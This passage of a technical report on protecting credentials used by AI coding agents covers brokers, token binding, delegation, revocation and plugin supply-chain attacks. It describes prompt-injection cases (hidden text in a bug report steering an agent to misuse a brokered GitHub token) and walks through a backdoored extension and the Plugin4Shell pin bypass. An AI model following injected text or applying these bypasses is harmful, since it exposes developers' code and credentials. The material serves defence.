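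1. The agent names a connector, here "company GitHub", and describes the request: the method POST, the path for pull requests in one repository, and a body with a title and two branch names. It supplies no token. The connector is the broker's record of a service, with its address, its secret, and the place in a request where the secret belongs.
2. The broker compares the destination with the address in the connector. If the agent has asked for any other host, the broker refuses.
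3. The broker checks the method and path against its policy, which might allow the agent to open pull requests but not to merge them or to delete a repository. It can also check the size and format of the body, and stop to ask a person.
4. The broker adds the token to the request and sends it to GitHub over an encrypted connection.
5. GitHub replies with the details of the new pull request. The broker removes any credential that appears in the reply and passes the rest to the agent.

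The fifth step is needed because some services repeat part of a request in their error messages, which would put the token back in the model's context. A filter that looks only for the exact token would miss an encoded copy. The broker should also refuse any request that already contains a token. Otherwise hidden text could give the agent the attacker's own GitHub token, and the agent would upload the company's code to the attacker's account at an address the broker allows.

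Unlike a broker, Git's credential helpers do not keep a stored token out of the agent's reach. They supply the token when Git needs it, and another program running under the same account can request it in the same way.

### Three designs

Maiti's design puts the broker in a sidecar, a helper container that runs beside the agent's container on the same server. The agent sends requests for Anthropic's model to a local address, and the sidecar adds the API key, forwards each request and returns the response. The sidecar also limits the rate and size of requests and the addresses they can go to. Kubernetes, the system that runs the containers, stores the keys and controls who may read them.

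The Corvic vault that Kenney and colleagues tested is part of a hosted platform. The agent runs code in the platform's sandbox, and that code receives a list of connector names. When the code calls a connector's declared address, the platform adds the secret as a header, outside the sandbox.

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) places a broker on the agent's own machine and makes the permissions much narrower. The agent opens a session and asks for a capability, such as permission to send POST requests to one path on one host with a body in a fixed format. A policy grants the request, refuses it or requires further approval. If the policy grants it, the agent receives a handle that works only in that session, for a limited time and a limited number of calls. Each call carries a sequence number, a one-time value and a timestamp, so an attacker who records a call cannot replay it.

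CapSeal also covers SSH, the protocol for logging in to remote machines. Developers often let a remote session use their SSH key through a forwarding channel. This never reveals the key, but whoever controls the channel can log in wherever the key is valid. CapSeal's broker instead runs the remote command itself, and only if the command fits an approved template and the machine's identity key matches a stored copy.

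These handles resemble the capabilities that Hardy proposed, except that the agent requests them itself instead of receiving them from the user, and hidden text can lead it to request more than the task needs. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of multi-agent systems, lists such requests among its threats. Only CapSeal's policy can block these requests, so the agent's access is only as narrow as that policy.

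Where a broker runs also affects what it can withstand. Jin and colleagues assume that the operating system keeps the broker and the agent apart, and they exclude attackers with administrator rights. A broker that runs under the developer's own account, with its secrets in the home folder, would not meet that assumption, because the agent could open the same files. On a laptop, the broker needs its own account. The container system separates a sidecar from the agent, and a hosted vault runs on a different machine.

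### What the tests measured

Maiti reports no test of the sidecar. The abstract presents the architecture as deployed over 90 days, but at the latest stage the paper describes, the company's machines still kept credentials in files with tight permissions. The sidecar belongs to the next stage, which Maiti calls the migration target. The claim that it removes the whole class of credential exposure is plausible, but it rests on the design. The audit results do not support it because they come from machines without the sidecar.

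Kenney and colleagues tested the Corvic vault in two experiments on 27 September 2026. In each, code in the sandbox had one connector, to GitHub in one experiment and to FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, in the other. Probes searched the environment variables and 12 file locations where programs often keep credentials, and tried the internal addresses from which Amazon's and Google's clouds give a machine its own credentials. All 16 probes, which covered seven kinds of control, gave the results the researchers had specified in advance.

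The experiments needed controls because a sandbox with no network connection would also have leaked nothing. As a positive control, the code asked GitHub which user was logged in. GitHub returned an authenticated identity although the code had supplied no token, so the vault must have added a token. As negative controls, the code sent requests to three echo services, which return whatever they receive, and to OpenAI's API, for which it had no connector. The echo services returned no credential, and OpenAI rejected the request because it lacked one. In these tests, the vault appears to have attached the GitHub token only to the request to GitHub.

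The FRED connector failed because it was set up to send the key in a header, while FRED expects the key in the web address and returned a missing-key error. Kenney and colleagues treat this as a safe failure because no secret escaped, and they scored whether a connector worked separately from whether it was secure. They conclude that storing keys centrally does not ensure that anyone has configured them correctly. The failure also weakens the first experiment in a way they do not discuss. There was no evidence that the vault attached the FRED key to any request, and a vault that never sent the key would have passed the same echo test. Almost all the evidence that a secret goes to only one address therefore comes from the GitHub experiment.

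All five researchers work for Corvic AI, and they tested their own company's product in their own account. They acknowledge that their sample is too small to give a failure rate and that their search patterns could miss an unfamiliar kind of credential. They did not test redirects, in which an approved service sends the caller to another address, or an approved service that has itself become malicious, though an attacker would try both early. They also did not try to steer an agent, and they think the most valuable next experiment would be to run an established prompt injection benchmark against the vault.

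Jin and colleagues compared a prototype of CapSeal with two setups that gave the agent the secret directly. When scripted prompts asked for an API key, both of these setups leaked it in every trial and CapSeal never did. An agent that holds a key is likely to leak it when given a script designed to extract it, so this result confirms that the mechanism works but does not estimate how often real agents leak keys. The other security tests found no difference between the setups. None leaked an SSH key, and none made an authenticated request outside its permitted scope in about 100 trials each, a count inferred from the published confidence intervals. Since the setups without CapSeal's checks also made no out-of-scope requests, that test cannot show that the checks prevent misuse.

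CapSeal added a median of 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 milliseconds to an SSH command, with all servers on the local machine. Maiti puts a model's reply time at 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so the delay is no reason to avoid a broker. Independent evidence on how much brokers reduce leaks is still missing. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) lists brokers among the open research directions and notes that no benchmark measures leakage under realistic development conditions.

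### Misuse through the broker

Suppose hidden text in a stranger's bug report leads the agent to open a pull request with a concealed flaw in the code. The agent names the right connector, the host is GitHub, and the policy allows pull requests, so the broker adds the token and sends the request. The attacker has used the company's credential without seeing it.

Neither a broker nor token binding stops an attacker from steering the agent. The review *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) concludes that no type of credential is enough by itself.

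Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after introducing a vault. Each score is the threat's likelihood times its impact, both rated from 1 to 5.

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Code finds a credential where it runs | 20 | 4 |
| Credential sent to the wrong address | 20 | 4 |
| Replay of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
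| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |
| Prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Over-privileged connector | 20 | 15 |

The vault's makers assigned these scores using their own judgement, and they warn that the scores only rank priorities. The pattern is still informative because it runs against their commercial interest. The score for the over-privileged connector, which can do more than the task requires, barely improves, because a token that can delete a repository can still delete it when a broker sends the request.

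Kenney and colleagues lower the risk score for prompt injection from 25 to 12, which looks generous. If the ratings are whole numbers, 12 can only be 3 times 4, so they must have lowered both likelihood and impact. A vault doesn't make a model less likely to follow hidden text. Lowering the likelihood makes sense only if it means the chance that an injection causes serious harm, which depends on what the connectors can do.

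Even so, misuse through a broker gives an attacker less than a copied token would. The attacker has to keep steering the agent and stay within the policy, and loses access when the agent stops. Every request also goes through the broker, so an investigator can use one log to find out what the attacker did.

The damage that remains possible depends on how detailed the policy is. Kenney and colleagues recommend checking the host, method, path, format and volume of each request with ordinary code outside the model, and requiring a person's approval for actions such as deletion, publication outside the company and bulk export. A rule that checks only the host is weak, because GitHub holds both the company's private code and any repository an attacker creates. SC Media reports that one of Novee's later attacks on Claude Code carried data out by encoding it in requests to a repository on Hugging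 Face, a site for sharing AI models that many companies would have good reason to approve. A rule that names individual repositories would stop this kind of attack, but someone has to write it and update it whenever a developer starts a new project.

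## Limiting what a stolen or misused credential can do

A company can build some of a broker's limits into the credential itself. What a thief can do with a stolen token depends on what it permits, how long it lasts, whether it works without a matching key, and how fast the owner can cancel it.

### Scope

Scope is the set of actions and resources that a credential covers. Limiting it matters most against a steered agent, because short lifetimes and token binding don't stop one. The GitHub token in the company's broker could be a fine-grained token, which is limited to particular repositories and permissions. If it can only write code and open pull requests in one repository, an attacker who misuses it can damage that repository but can't read the company's other private code.

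Broad tokens remain common partly because software requests them. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, shares one GitHub login among its extensions. Isaschar's *Revoking Your Token Won't Save You* explains that once a developer has signed in for GitHub Copilot, any other extension can request the same login in the background. Without any prompt, that extension may receive a token that can read and change every repository the developer owns. In June 2026, Isaschar's employer Knostic, which sells security tools for AI coding, found two extensions that used this method. Both disappeared from the marketplace before anyone had installed them.

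Model providers let customers limit what a key can do. According to Anthropic's *Authentication*, a company can limit a key to one workspace, and the tokens that Anthropic issues to phone and Mac apps only let them send messages to a model. But narrow scopes take work to maintain. A developer whose agent moves between five projects needs five tokens or one broad one, and will probably choose the broad one unless the company automates the choice of token.

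### Lifetime

A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a copied credential. If a thief copies a 60-minute token at a random moment, it will stay valid for another 30 minutes on average. The average is very different for other credentials.

| Credential | Lifetime | Average time left when stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Typical access token | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Anthropic API key, shortest preset | 3 hours | 90 minutes |
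| Anthropic API key, longest preset | 30 days | 15 days |
| Claude Code token for build machines | 1 year | 6 months |
| claude.ai browser session in daily use | 28 days, renewed by use | Nearly 28 days |
| API key without expiry | No limit | Until someone revokes it |

Scripps AI Enablement's guide to Claude Code describes the command that creates the one-year token. Unlike the other credentials, the browser session renews with use. Anthropic's *How do I log out of all active sessions?* explains that activity on the site resets the session to 28 days, as often as every hour. A session stolen from an active user therefore has nearly 28 days left. The thief's own visits presumably renew it too, so it would not expire as long as the thief kept using it.

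Thieves often take time to use or sell what they steal. If a token with lifetime L is stolen at a random point in that lifetime and first used d minutes later, the chance that it still works is 1 − d/L, and the usable time averages (L − d)²/2L. With a delay of 20 minutes, a 60-minute token still works two times in three and gives about 13 minutes of use on average, while a delay of an hour or more makes it useless.

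Even so, the supplier of stolen keys to Jet Night spent roughly $125,000 an hour, and at that rate half an hour would cost about $60,000.

These averages assume the thief took only the access token. A stolen refresh token cancels the benefit of the access token's short lifetime, and agents usually store the two together. OpenAI's guide to running Codex on build machines tells users to check that the login file contains a refresh token, which Codex needs to renew its login. It also tells them to use each copy of the file on only one machine or in one sequence of jobs. This suggests OpenAI replaces the refresh token at each renewal, so a thief and the owner could not both keep renewing from the same copy.

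Okta recommends keeping the refresh token in a keychain or password manager, which leaves only the short-lived token exposed. On servers and build machines, a company can avoid refresh tokens by using workload identity federation. The platform that runs a job, such as GitHub or a cloud provider, gives the job a short-lived signed statement of its identity. The job sends the statement to the model provider, which checks the signature and returns a short-lived access token. When the token expires, the job repeats the exchange. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* confirms that this exchange returns no refresh token. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* extends the method to Claude Code.

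Setting up federation doesn't always end reliance on long-lived keys. Anthropic warns that a long-lived cloud key that can obtain identity statements brings back the original problem one step earlier. Aembit, which sells access management for software, notes that an old API key left in an environment variable takes precedence over Anthropic's federation without warning, so a team could set up federation and keep using the old key for months. In OpenAI's Codex, by contrast, either of the federation variables overrides API keys and stored logins.

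The company also has to write rules for which jobs qualify. In OpenAI's example, the rule accepts a GitHub job only if it belongs to one named repository and runs on the main branch. But when someone opens a new issue, GitHub also runs the jobs it triggers on the main branch, so the rule would accept an agent that is reading a stranger's bug report, which is the situation Novee exploited.

### Spending caps and address allowlists

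A spending cap limits losses even while a thief holds a valid key. Okta notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers let customers cap usage on their keys. If an agent normally spends $40 a day and the company caps its key at $100 a day, a thief can cost the company $100 a day instead of $125,000 an hour. Each key should have its own cap, because under a company-wide cap one thief could use up the budget for every agent.

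A cap doesn't limit what a thief can read. It also gives less protection to heavy users like METR, where a cap high enough for normal work would have left room for a costly theft. A cap on AI keys doesn't stop a thief from using a general cloud key to turn on new AI services.

With an address allowlist, the provider refuses requests from any network address not on the list. This suits a company server with a fixed address. Developers who work from home need a VPN that sends their traffic through the company's addresses, and build jobs on GitHub's own machines share addresses with other customers' jobs. Malware such as GhostSocks can also help a thief get around the allowlist.

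### How DPoP ties a token to a key

Token binding ties a token to a private key that stays with the client, and the server refuses the token unless the sender proves it holds that key. For OAuth tokens, the main scheme is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) defined in the internet standards document RFC 9449. Suppose the agent on the example laptop needs to read the company's issue tracker, and both the harness and the tracker support DPoP.

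1. The harness creates a key pair. The private key makes signatures, and the public key lets anyone check them.
2. The harness asks the authorisation server, the service that issues tokens, for an access token. It attaches a proof, which is a small signed message containing the public key, a random identifier, the time, and the method and address of this request.
3. The authorisation server checks the proof and issues an access token that works only with that public key.
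4. For each request to the issue tracker, the harness signs a new proof. This one also contains a hash of the access token, which is a short fingerprint computed from it.
5. The tracker checks that the signature matches the public key in the proof, that the method and address match the actual request, that the time is recent, and that the hash matches the token. It also checks that the token belongs to this public key. If any check fails, it refuses the request.

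A thief who has only the token cannot sign a proof with the right key, and a proof signed with the thief's own key fails the last of the standard's twelve checks. Stealing a proof along with the token helps only a little, because the proof works for one method and one address, and the server should accept it only for seconds or minutes. If the server records the identifiers of the proofs it receives, each proof works only once.

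The proof doesn't cover the request body, so a thief who captures an unused proof could send it with a different body. Fett and colleagues accept this to keep the scheme simple and rely on the encrypted connection to prevent capture in transit.

For programs on a user's device, DPoP binds the refresh token as well. That removes the main weakness of short-lived access tokens, provided the private key stays secret. The standard doesn't require the client to keep the key in hardware, and an infostealer can copy a key stored in an ordinary file along with the tokens, as happened to the device key that OpenClaw stored on disk.

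### How Device Bound Session Credentials work

DPoP requires software that signs every request, but most websites use cookies, which the browser attaches automatically. An earlier scheme, Token Binding, tried to tie cookies to the encrypted connection between browser and site. Delitz (2025), in *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained*, a post from the login-software company Corbado, writes that it failed because large sites often end the encrypted connection on a separate machine, and passing the binding information from there to the servers that handle logins proved too difficult.

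Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), which Google designed with Microsoft, works through ordinary web requests instead.

1. The user logs in, and the site's reply invites the browser to register a key.
2. The browser creates a key pair in the computer's hardware-backed store, which is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) on Windows and the Secure Enclave on a Mac, and sends the public key to the site.
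3. The site stores the public key with the session and issues a cookie that lasts only a few minutes.
4. The browser sends the cookie with each request as usual, without signing anything.
5. When the cookie expires, the browser holds back the next request and signs a random challenge from the site. The site checks the signature and issues a new cookie, and the browser then sends the request.

Delitz gives the example of a cookie that lasts five minutes. A thief who copies it at a random moment has an average of two and a half minutes to use it, and cannot renew it from another computer. Someone who later bought the log could not use the session.

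Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) argue in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* that software alone can't reliably stop malware from copying cookies on any operating system. They report a "significant reduction" in session theft where Google has used an early version of Device Bound Session Credentials, but give no figure. Google built the scheme and the evidence comes from its own accounts, so it is still unclear how much theft the scheme prevents elsewhere.

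The protection also has gaps that a user wouldn't notice. According to Google's *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, the session falls back to ordinary cookies on a device without secure key storage. Ackerman and colleagues are still extending the protocol to single sign-on, in which one company login opens many other services. Until they finish, a company can't assume that a bound login protects the separate sessions those services create.

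### Who supports binding now

Browser support is uneven. Delitz checked it on 3 October 2026.

| Browser | DBSC support |
|---|---|
| Chrome on Windows | Yes, on computers with a TPM |
| Chrome on macOS | Rolling out since version 147 |
| Edge | Yes, since version 147 |
| Safari | No implementation announced |
| Firefox | None, and Mozilla opposes the design |

Delitz found no production support on Linux, Android or iOS. The Edge entry matches Microsoft's (2026) release notes, which don't name the operating systems. The specification is at an early stage, since the web standards body W3C published its first public draft in August 2025.

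DBSC protects a login session only if both the browser and the website support it. Google turned it on by default on 28 May 2026 for Workspace customers who use Chrome on Windows, according to its *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026), and Delitz reports that eligible personal accounts also have it. Gemini users on those computers benefit too because they use the same login. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have announced DBSC for claude.ai or ChatGPT. OpenAI offers an optional setting that shortens login sessions for ChatGPT and Codex, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT advanced account security adds passkeys and hardware keys*.

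DBSC also protects only browser cookies. Claude Code and Codex keep OAuth tokens outside the browser, so even if claude.ai fully supported DBSC, the login file on the example laptop would still be as easy to copy. DPoP could protect that file, but evidence that either company supports it is hard to find. Anthropic describes both its API keys and its federated tokens as bearer credentials. OpenAI has an option that requires programs calling its API to send an accepted client certificate along with their token. OpenAI doesn't say that a token works only with the certificate used to obtain it, so a thief with a different accepted certificate might still be able to use a stolen token.

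### What an attacker on the device can still do

Fett and colleagues state that DPoP no longer guarantees security once an attacker can run code inside the client. Even if the key is held in hardware, the attacker can sign proofs with it as long as the device is online and use those proofs on another computer.

The attacker can also sign proofs dated in the future to use elsewhere. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs at work and uses them later on another computer, where the bank's audit controls don't apply. A server can prevent this by sending the client an unpredictable value that each new proof must include, but the standard makes this optional. Even without it, a short token lifetime helps, because each proof contains the hash of a particular access token, so the attacker can't prepare proofs for tokens that don't exist yet.

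An attacker who can run code inside the client may also not need the victim's key. The code can sometimes start a new login without the user noticing and attach the attacker's key to the resulting tokens. The attacker can then use those tokens even when the victim's device is off.

An attacker who steers the agent with hidden text needs none of these tricks, because the harness signs the resulting requests like any others.

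### Whose identity the agent uses

Services use the identity behind a credential to decide what to allow and what to write in their logs. The example agent acts as the developer. This takes no extra setup, and a service that already restricts what each employee can see applies the same restrictions to the agent. For example, if an employee can't open the payroll files, their agent can't either.

An agent that uses a developer's credentials gets all of the developer's rights, even for the smallest task. The service's log records only the developer's name, so it doesn't show whether the developer or the agent took an action such as deleting a database.

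Giving an agent its own account lets the company grant the agent fewer rights than the person it works for, record its actions under its own name, and cancel its access without locking the person out. Someone has to own each of these accounts and remove it when the agent is no longer in use. Separate accounts can also widen access. If an agent's account can read every personnel file and any employee can give the agent a task, an employee can use it to read files that are otherwise closed to them, which makes the agent a confused deputy like the compiler in Hardy's example.

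Anthropic offers both personal and service account keys. A personal key acts as the user, with the user's permissions, and stops working when the user leaves the company. A service account key acts as an account that the company manages. An older type, the workspace key, belongs to no one and keeps working after its creator has left. Anthropic recommends personal keys for a developer's own scripts and service accounts for shared or automated work. This division seems reasonable for agents too, because when an agent runs unattended, no one is there to exercise the judgement that would justify giving it a person's full rights.

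### Delegation

With OAuth token exchange, defined in RFC 8693 (2020), an agent can send the authorisation server the user's token and its own, and name the service it needs to reach. The server returns a new token that identifies the user as the subject and the agent as the current actor. The service can then apply the limits on both the user and the agent, and record both names.

The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only the user, so the service can't tell that an agent was involved. The standard lets the authorisation server decide how far to narrow the new token. When agents pass work along a chain, the token can list the earlier actors, but under the standard this list is informational and services are not to base access decisions on it.

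Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives agents their own identities in the same directory that many companies use for employee accounts. *Your AI Agent Doesn't Need an API Key*, a developer's blog post, describes combining it with Anthropic's federation. The agent presents a token from Microsoft's directory and receives a short-lived Claude token for a service account. The company can then disable API keys in that workspace. Because the Claude token is for the service account, the company has to record elsewhere which employee gave the agent its task.

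Since June 2025, the authorisation rules for MCP have required a client to name the MCP server it wants a token for. The server must refuse tokens meant for any other service and must not pass a client's token on to another service. Otherwise, a malicious server could collect tokens from its users and try them elsewhere. Fett and colleagues had earlier called this kind of restriction "prohibitively cumbersome" for many deployments and preferred binding. The MCP rules apply only to servers that the agent reaches over the web. Under the protocol, a local server should take its credentials from its environment, where they are as exposed as other keys in variables.

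In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for AI agents. It proposed a project to show how companies could apply existing standards such as OAuth to agents, and asked for comments, but set no requirements.

Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) propose writing an agent's limits into the token that delegates authority to it (*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, Accenture Labs, September). Each token is a signed record of who granted it, which agent may use it, for which service, within what limits and until when. In their example, a user gives a travel agent called Atlas a budget of $5,000 for a trip to Paris. Atlas grants a flight-booking agent $1,500 and permission to hold seats but not to pay for them. An airline that receives the flight-booking agent's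 token can trace the grants back to the user and refuse the request if any step added rights. The user can cancel both agents' permissions by revoking the grant to Atlas.

This is closer to what Hardy wanted than CapSeal is, because the user hands over the capability instead of the agent requesting it. The signing keys stay in a separate "wallet" program that the model can't read. Hidden text could still cause the flight agent to hold the wrong seats, but the agent could not spend more than $1,500.

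Within the user's original grant, however, the limits depend on Atlas, which is itself a language model that someone could steer into granting too much. Checking that each grant is narrower than the last is easy for a budget but much harder for a purpose such as "flights suitable for the trip". Subramanian and Sengupta acknowledge that the test differs between fields. Airlines and banks would also have to agree to accept these tokens.

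### Revocation after a theft

How fast a service can cancel a token depends on how it checks tokens. Subramanian and Sengupta point out that if a service validates a token without contacting anyone, revocation is "extremely hard or even impossible". Checking with a central service each time makes revocation work but slows every request, a tradeoff they think is worthwhile in most cases. Work already in progress may also continue after a token is cancelled. OpenAI's *Access tokens* says that a revoked token can't start new Codex runs, but that doesn't establish whether existing runs stop.

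The owner has to revoke credentials from a clean machine. In August 2026 Anthropic found that thieves were using stolen Claude sessions. It signed the affected users out and removed their saved payment cards. In a notice quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Warning* (2026), it cautioned that malware still on the computer could steal the next login the same way. The thief may also get any new passwords and keys that a developer creates on the infected laptop.

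A sensible order for the example laptop would be:

1. Disconnect the laptop from the network and move to a clean device.
2. Secure the email account and the company login, with new passwords and new second factors. People log in to claude.ai through Google or a link sent by email, so a thief who still controls the mailbox can get back in.
3. Revoke the credentials that can create other credentials, such as the cloud key, the GitHub token and any refresh tokens.
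4. Look for anything the thief created with them, such as new login keys, API keys, accounts and build jobs, and remove it.
5. Replace every secret that the stolen credentials could read, including those in the company's code and build settings.
6. Erase and reinstall the laptop before logging in on it again.

For a routine move off old workspace keys, Anthropic advises deploying the new key, confirming that it works, and only then deleting the old one. After a theft, that overlap gives the thief more time, so the company should cancel the stolen key first and accept the interruption. Anthropic's option to disable a key can make this decision easier, because an administrator can switch the key back on if the alarm turns out to be false.

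People are most likely to miss the fourth step. One of the VS Code extensions that Knostic found was designed to add an SSH key to the victim's GitHub account under the name "vscode-recovery". SSH keys let a computer read and change code without a password or token. The attacker's server created the key pair and kept the private half, so the attacker would still have access to the code after the victim revoked the stolen token, changed the password and uninstalled the extension.

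Isaschar worked this out by reading the extension's code, and confirmed that the attacker's server was running and producing keys. The attack might not have worked as written, because GitHub requires a specific permission to add an SSH key, and Isaschar doesn't list it among the permissions the extension requested. A token with that permission would make the attack possible, and a cloud key that can create new users carries the same risk.

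Revoking a stolen token before checking for planted SSH keys seems safer than the reverse order, which Isaschar advises. A thief whose token still works could add another key after the owner removes the first. The owner should do both within minutes, because a planted key gives access to the code until it is removed.

Revoking access can take several steps even with one provider. The button that logs a user out of claude.ai everywhere is on the website but not in the mobile apps, so the clean device needs a browser. Claude Code's tokens are on a different settings page, where the user has to delete them individually, and API keys are in the developer console. A company can revoke its employees' access only on accounts it controls. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can be set to restrict logins to the company's organisation, which keeps developers from using personal accounts that the company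 can't revoke.

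## Verifying the agent's software, plugins and updates

Narrow scopes and bound tokens limit what a thief can do with a copied credential. They do much less against malicious code inside the harness or a plugin, because that code already runs under the developer's account on the laptop the token is bound to. An organisation therefore also has to check that its devices run the software it approved, and check again after every update.

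### How code reaches an agent

Code reaches the example laptop by several routes. The developer runs an installer for Claude Code, then uses the code editor's marketplace to add an extension that shows the agent inside the editor. The agent's plugins come from other marketplaces, many of which are lists that point to repositories on GitHub or a similar host. Claude Code, the extension and the plugins may then update themselves in the background. The software company Red Hat (2026) warns that no part of a Claude Code plugin runs in a sandbox and that every part has all of the user's permissions.

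Agents sometimes choose what to install. Some websites publish a file called llms.txt, which tells language models where to find documentation and tools. Researchers at an Israeli start-up collected 8,265 such files from the sites of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026). Of these files, 120, each on a different site, referred to a software package or domain name that nobody had registered. An attacker could have registered these names. The researchers registered a handful themselves and uploaded packages that would contact their server when a machine ran them, and the first contact came within an hour.

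People choosing an extension usually look at the publisher's name, which attackers can imitate. Microsoft restricts its extension marketplace to its own products, so Cursor, Windsurf and other editors built on VS Code's open-source code use Open VSX, a marketplace run by the Eclipse Foundation. In 2025 a developer who used Cursor lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency after installing a fake extension for the Solidity programming language from Open VSX. SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft* reports that a second fake appeared after Open VSX removed the first. Its publisher's name matched that of the real developer, Juan Blanco, except for a capital "I" in place of the "l", which looks identical in Cursor's font. The listing showed 2 million downloads, compared with 61,000 for the original.

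The same extension name can also belong to different publishers in different marketplaces. Editors based on VS Code inherited its list of recommended extensions, including some that nobody had registered on Open VSX, the marketplace these editors use. The security company Koi claimed several of these names before an attacker could. Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* reports that one of its placeholder extensions got more than 500 installs because editors recommended it, even though it did nothing and was labelled as a placeholder.

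A publisher badge is better evidence than a name alone because the marketplace has checked who owns the account, but it doesn't cover individual releases. For those, a publisher can provide a signature by signing a hash of the file with a private key, so anyone can check that the key's holder approved exactly that file. A pin specifies the exact version that an agent should fetch. Git, which stores most plugin code, identifies each saved version, or commit, by a 40-character hash, so a pin to a commit should always lead to the same code.

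| Check | What it establishes | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher badge | Which account the release came from | A thief using the real account, or an intruder in the marketplace |
| Signature | The key's holder approved this exact file | A thief who has the key or controls the publisher's build machine |
| Pin to an exact version | Which version the agent requested | An agent that never confirms what it received |
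| Hash comparison after installation | The installed files match the approved ones | Malicious code that the reviewer overlooked |

Some software has none of these checks. According to Red Hat, a developer who reinstalls a Claude Code plugin gets whatever is on the repository's main branch, with no pinned version and no hash. This probably applies only to marketplaces that don't list a commit for each plugin, since Claude Code supports pins. Build machines have the same problem when a job refers to someone else's GitHub action as "@main". Each run then executes the latest code on that branch, often with a token that can change the company's repository.

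### The Claude Code extension of 29 October 2026

On 29 October 2026, Cursor discovered that its marketplace was offering a version of the Claude Code extension that Anthropic had not made. It was available for about 11 hours, from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Cursor's *Security notice* named version 2.1.313 and put the number of affected users at no more than 5,000. The updated Japanese edition, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, added version 2.1.312 and specified Windows and Mac computers. Affected users had installed or updated the extension from its usual listing, under Anthropic's name.

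Punto Informatico's *Estensione Claude Code di Cursor installa backdoor SSH* notes that Cursor has not explained how the attackers got the altered versions into its marketplace. Cursor audited access, replaced its keys and rebuilt the marketplace. These steps would fit an intrusion into the marketplace itself but don't prove one. Anthropic said that the attackers had not compromised its systems or its employees' laptops. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analysed the code, and Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that Microsoft found no malicious copy in its own marketplace or on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages.

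Phorion, a Mac security company, reported finding version 2.1.313 of the extension on Open VSX, but Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputes this, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor*.

The attackers had put their code at the start of the extension's main file and left the rest intact. The code ran as soon as the editor loaded the file, even if the developer never opened Claude Code. It sent the attackers the computer's name, the username, the public network address and the developer's Git email address. It also sent the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials. Calum Hall, Phorion's chief executive, points out that an attacker can use such a list to choose which machines to enter first.

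The code then tried to give the attackers SSH access to the laptop by adding their public key to authorized_keys, the file that lists the keys a computer accepts for login. To get past the router or firewall, it made the laptop connect to the attackers' server and keep the connection open as a tunnel, through which they could reach the laptop. A start-up entry relaunched the tunnel after a restart, and a script retried the connection about every 60 seconds. On Windows, the entry was a scheduled task called SysMon, the name of a genuine Microsoft monitoring tool.

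The tunnel is useless unless the laptop runs an SSH service that accepts logins, and most laptops don't. The code tried to turn the service on, but TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code, estensione falsa su Cursor installava backdoor SSH* describes mistakes that prevented this on Macs and on Windows. On a Mac, the code ran a command to check remote login and looked for the word "Off" in the output. Without administrator rights the command returned only an error, so the code never tried to turn the service on. On Windows, it tried to run its commands through a Unix program that standard Windows computers lack.

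According to Cursor, turning on the remote login service requires administrator rights that the extension lacked on most computers, so fixing these mistakes alone would not have helped the attackers much. Some developers turn on remote login to reach their computer from elsewhere, and Hall says the backdoor was ready to use on Macs where the owner had already done so. Cursor does not say how many machines the attackers entered, but there were at most 5,000 installations.

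Uninstalling the extension leaves the attackers' key, the start-up entry and the tunnel scripts in place, because the code had copied them outside the extension's folder. Cursor published scripts that remove them, and a command that searches authorized_keys for the attackers' label, "svc-telemetry". If the label is missing, the command reports that the machine is not affected. This is a reasonable test of whether the code ran, but an attacker who had logged in could have changed the label or added a second key. Phorion therefore suggests searching the SSH logs too. A login through the tunnel appears to come from the laptop itself, so the entry to look for is a local login that used the attackers' key.

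Cursor advises owners to isolate an affected machine, remove the attackers' files, decide whether to rebuild it, and replace every credential it could reach, working from a trusted computer. The code sent no credential values, but Cursor notes that the attackers could have taken them later through the backdoor. If the logs show a login through the backdoor, erasing the machine is safer than running the script. Cursor also had the hosting company take the attackers' server offline, so the remaining tunnels have nothing to connect to. The clean version of the extension is 2.1.314.

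### Plugin4Shell

In the October case, users received a version that someone had tampered with. Pinning to a reviewed commit should prevent that. In September 2026 the security company AIR published a flaw it called Plugin4Shell, which let attackers bypass such pins in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* and IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* explain how it worked.

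The flaw depends on the difference between a commit and a branch. A commit's identifier is computed from its contents, so an attacker can't practically create different code with the same identifier. A branch is a label that can move from one commit to another, and its owner chooses the name. In Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, the attack had four steps.

1. An attacker who controls a plugin's repository saves a harmless commit. The marketplace reviews it and lists the plugin with that commit's identifier as the pin.
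2. The attacker creates a branch whose name is the same 40 characters, puts malicious code on it, and makes it the repository's default branch.
3. The agent downloads the repository and tells Git to switch to the pinned identifier. Git finds a branch with that name and switches to the branch instead.
4. Git reports success, and the agent loads the malicious code.

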